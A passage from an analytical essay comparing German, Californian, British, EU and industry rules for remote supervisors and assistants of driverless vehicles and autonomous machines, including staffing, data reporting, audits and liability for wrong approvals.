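An implementing ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets the supervisor's qualifications. A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. She must also have completed the manufacturer's training on the vehicle and hold a licence for its class. More than three penalty points on her driving record disqualify her.

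These are high standards for someone who decides whether a van may pass a lorry, and they may not be the relevant ones. An engineering degree would help her work out why a sensor has failed, but it probably does little to help her spot a pedestrian partly hidden behind the lorry.

With the owner's consent, the engineer can have helpers do the checking if they have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The vehicle's maker must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Helpers who approve manoeuvres also need a driving licence for the vehicle's class. A control centre could therefore employ one engineer and several former bus drivers, which might work better than employing only engineers.

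Before a supervisor may end a minimal risk condition, the ordinance also requires her to investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and to document the result. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the owner's staff must get it off the road immediately, and she investigates afterwards. The six-second approval in the earlier example would leave little time for these steps.

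If every request follows such a stop, and the investigation and the note take two minutes, the invented fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each sending two requests an hour, would need 200 people working without a break. At 30 seconds a request, it would need 50. To keep people busy only 71% of the time at two minutes a request, the company would need about 280 on duty.

The section on supervisors doesn't limit how many vehicles each one may oversee, but an owner who applies to run vehicles in an area must prove that somebody can release manoeuvres and switch off the system there at all times. If the authority learns that this is no longer assured, it must withdraw its permission. A backlog like the one during the San Francisco power cut might count as a failure to meet this requirement, though the ordinance sets no maximum wait.

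Owners must also store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the delay and bandwidth of the link, and the commands that people send to the vehicle. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data and pass the non-personal part to universities for accident research. It can therefore ask for a figure that seven American companies withheld from Senator Markey. The list includes only released manoeuvres, so the number of proposals that supervisors refuse would have to be worked out from the stored commands. A refusal rate near zero would be a useful warning that people are approving without looking.

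### California's 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV calls them the most comprehensive in the nation (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They are the first in the state to cover remote assistants as well as remote drivers. The definitions in the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* closely follow the SAE standard, but they also allow a remote assistant to alert the automated driving system (ADS) that it needs to fall back to a safe stop, a mild form of override. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the requirements for remote staff to commercial services too.

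The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, sets out the requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers. Companies must tell the DMV who their assistants are, and train and certify them. Assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. They need a valid driver's licence, but the DMV has confirmed that it can be a foreign one, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines. Remote drivers need three years with a licence and a clean record.

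Among remote operators, only those who drive heavy vehicles have a limit on their hours, which is 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift. The limit would therefore not apply to Aurora's 12-hour shifts for people who only advise trucks. According to the Assembly's paper, California limits the hours of taxi drivers but not of remote robotaxi drivers.

| | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who may approve | An engineer or certified technician, or an experienced helper working for one | Anyone with a driver's licence whom the company has trained and certified |
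| What the regulator can learn about requests | Number and times of approvals, commands sent, delay on the link | What triggers requests, response times, average and maximum latency |
| If the staff cannot cope | The authority must withdraw permission for the area | The DMV may cut the fleet, the area or the hours |

The Californian information in the middle row comes from the safety case that a company must submit with its application. The safety case must also describe the data that assistants see, how the data help them understand the scene, and how the company trains them. It doesn't have to state how often assistants are wrong, which is the number that matters most for wrong approvals.

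The rules for trucks are unusually specific about what a remote assistant may approve, which the rules for robotaxis mostly leave to the company. When roadworks or an accident force a driverless truck off its approved route, the assistant must follow the directions of emergency or traffic staff, and may not choose the new route using only a commercial map such as Google's, which ignores bridge heights and weight limits. The assistant may use an alternative route only if the truck has to keep moving for safety, not to deliver freight on time.

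Other provisions respond to the San Francisco power cut. The Assembly's paper reports that Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more that day. The county transportation authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis was probably a count of these stops rather than of cars. Dispatchers rang the company 31 times and waited 53 minutes on one call. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

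Companies must now also report "immobilizations", defined narrowly as cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 17 minutes and moves off once a person answers its request doesn't count. If the rule had applied during the power cut, the reports would have included the 63 manual retrievals but probably not most of the 1,593 stops.

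### Britain and the federal United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the duty on companies. The government authorises a self-driving vehicle only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives, and a vehicle that carries nobody able to take over must have a licensed operator, which oversees the journey and deals with problems. The Act counts a vehicle as driving itself only if no person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a company can't obtain authorisation by having someone watch a screen, ready to stop the vehicle. This seems right, because people do that job badly. Companies that withhold safety information from the regulator commit an offence, and so can their senior managers.

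Regulations are to set the detailed conditions for operators, and in 2025 the government aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. It is too early to say whether British operators will have to limit the number of vehicles per person or report their staff's mistakes.

The United States has no federal equivalent. In March 2026, Markey's office found no federal standard for remote assistance. The federal government regulates how makers build vehicles and the states decide who may drive, and neither set of rules clearly covers a person who advises a vehicle. NHTSA can still investigate when something goes wrong, as it has over the school buses. But its recalls apply to vehicles and their equipment, so they suit a software fault better than an assistant's mistake.

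### Rules for mines and farms

From January 2027, the European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 will require new autonomous mobile machines to have a "supervisory function", which sends a remote supervisor information about the machine and warns her of dangers that need her intervention. The function may only let her stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. She may start or move it only if she can see its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

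A rule like this would have changed the near miss in Western Australia, where two trucks drove off after somebody removed the last vehicle holding them, although nobody who could see the area had started them. John Deere's remote reviewers might not meet the rule either, since five photographs of a stopped tractor may not count as seeing the working area. Permission to detour around a rock is also not a stop, a start or a move to safety. However, tractors mostly come under separate EU approval rules, so the requirement applies more directly to field robots and mining machines.

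ISO 17757, a voluntary international standard, covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, including the systems that locate them and the control of access to their work area. ISO 18497, also voluntary, does the same for farm machinery. Its 2024 edition, which replaced the original, has four parts, including ones on detecting obstacles, on the zones where machines may work alone, and on testing. Both standards are mainly for designers, and neither can ensure that a controller looks at the picture before she lets a stopped machine continue.

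Western Australia's 2015 code of practice is aimed at mine operators. A court can use it as evidence of what a careful mine would have done, although the code isn't law. Like the state's regulator after the near miss, the code leaves each mine to assess its own risks. This is defensible because a flat iron ore pit and a steep, wet one need different rules, but it means an outsider can't check a mine's practice against a fixed requirement.

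California's workplace safety rules require an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment while it moves, with a narrow exception for slow machines that follow furrows. In 2022 the state's safety standards board rejected a request from the tractor maker Monarch to relax this rule. A heavy freight lorry may now qualify for a permit to drive itself on a Californian freeway, but a tractor in an empty field still needs somebody on board. The rule protects farmworkers, who often work on foot close to the machines, and means that nobody has to rely on a phone notification to stop one. But a person riding a self-driving tractor, like a safety driver, sits through hours in which nothing happens.

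### The industry's best practice and the Waymo audit

The closest thing to a national rule for remote assistance on American roads is a voluntary best practice that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published in 2023. It gives companies common terms for the conditions that trigger a request for assistance and for the exchange that follows. It assumes that the automated driving system continues to do the driving while a person assists.

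Waymo says that TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit found it in line with this best practice. Auditors can confirm that training takes place, shifts are staffed, the software logs each session, and an agent's screen has no steering control, all of which outsiders previously had to take on the company's word.

The audit is much weaker evidence that the agents' answers are right. If the auditors watched 200 live requests and 2% were hazardous, they would see only four hazards, too few to tell a careful agent from a careless one. The wrong answer about the school bus came in January 2026, after the audit, and there is no sign that anyone had departed from procedure.

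If the best practice assumes that a vehicle stays safe whatever the remote assistant tells it, a company can comply fully without anyone having tested that assumption. An auditor could test it on a closed track by parking a school bus with its lights flashing, giving the cars wrong answers about it, and counting how many drive on.

### Who answers for a wrong approval?

Suppose a supervisor in Germany approves the van's manoeuvre when she shouldn't have, and the van hits an oncoming car. The owner is liable first, because German law makes a vehicle's owner pay for harm caused by its operation even if the owner did nothing wrong. Compulsory insurance covers both the owner and the supervisor. A paper by the German parliament's research service, Bundestag (2026), treats the Technical Supervision as a new bearer of liability and discusses a shift of liability towards makers. The supervisor could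 be liable for carelessness, and the maker could be liable if the van's software was defective.

The injured driver can be paid without settling any of that. She can also demand the stored data from the owner to support her claim, including the record of the release. The law suits fleets because, as Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, it centres entirely on owners rather than drivers, with duties that a private person could hardly fulfil.

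The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on a human operator who had little control over what happened. She argued that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

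The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits Elish's argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had removed the second operator, held back the alert and rarely checked the camera recordings. But the operator was streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame, and Elish's idea should not be used to excuse whatever an operator does.

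The argument applies better to a remote assistant. The agent in the Austin case did not choose the question's wording, the pictures, or how many requests came before it. A company could respond to her error by retraining her and changing nothing else.

The companies reply that the ADS remains responsible for the driving, so the assistant can't be at fault. The law in several places supports them. Under a 2017 Texas statute, the owner of the ADS counts as the vehicle's operator for traffic violations, so a citation for passing the bus would not go to an agent in Michigan. In California, police can now send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says this began on July 1, 2026. The Assembly's paper says January 1, which is less likely because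 the DMV adopted the rules in April.

Treating a wrong approval as the machine's error protects assistants, but it can also hide their part in it. A Californian notice must confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. The Assembly's paper doesn't list whether a person had advised the car to go among the details a notice must give, so the DMV would have to ask. If every wrong approval is recorded as the machine's error, engineers may look for a software fault and leave the confusing question on the screen. The German record is better in this respect because it ties a release to a time and the regulator can learn the supervisor's name.

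That record raises Elish's worry again, because German law puts the duties on a named person. The owner decides how many vehicles she covers, and the maker decides what she sees. She may also have to answer for a release that one of her helpers gave. She has some protection from the condition that the data must allow her to judge, if she can show afterwards what was on the screen.

It seems best to hold the company publicly responsible for every wrong approval, have its records show exactly what the person did, and penalize the person only for conduct like watching television on the job. A refusal rarely causes a crash, so an assistant who feared prosecution for honest mistakes would refuse whenever she had the slightest doubt, and stopped cars would block the road. Targets for handling time push her toward approving. A company that paid for both wrong approvals and blocked lanes would have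 reason to balance the two, but California's notices carry no set penalty.
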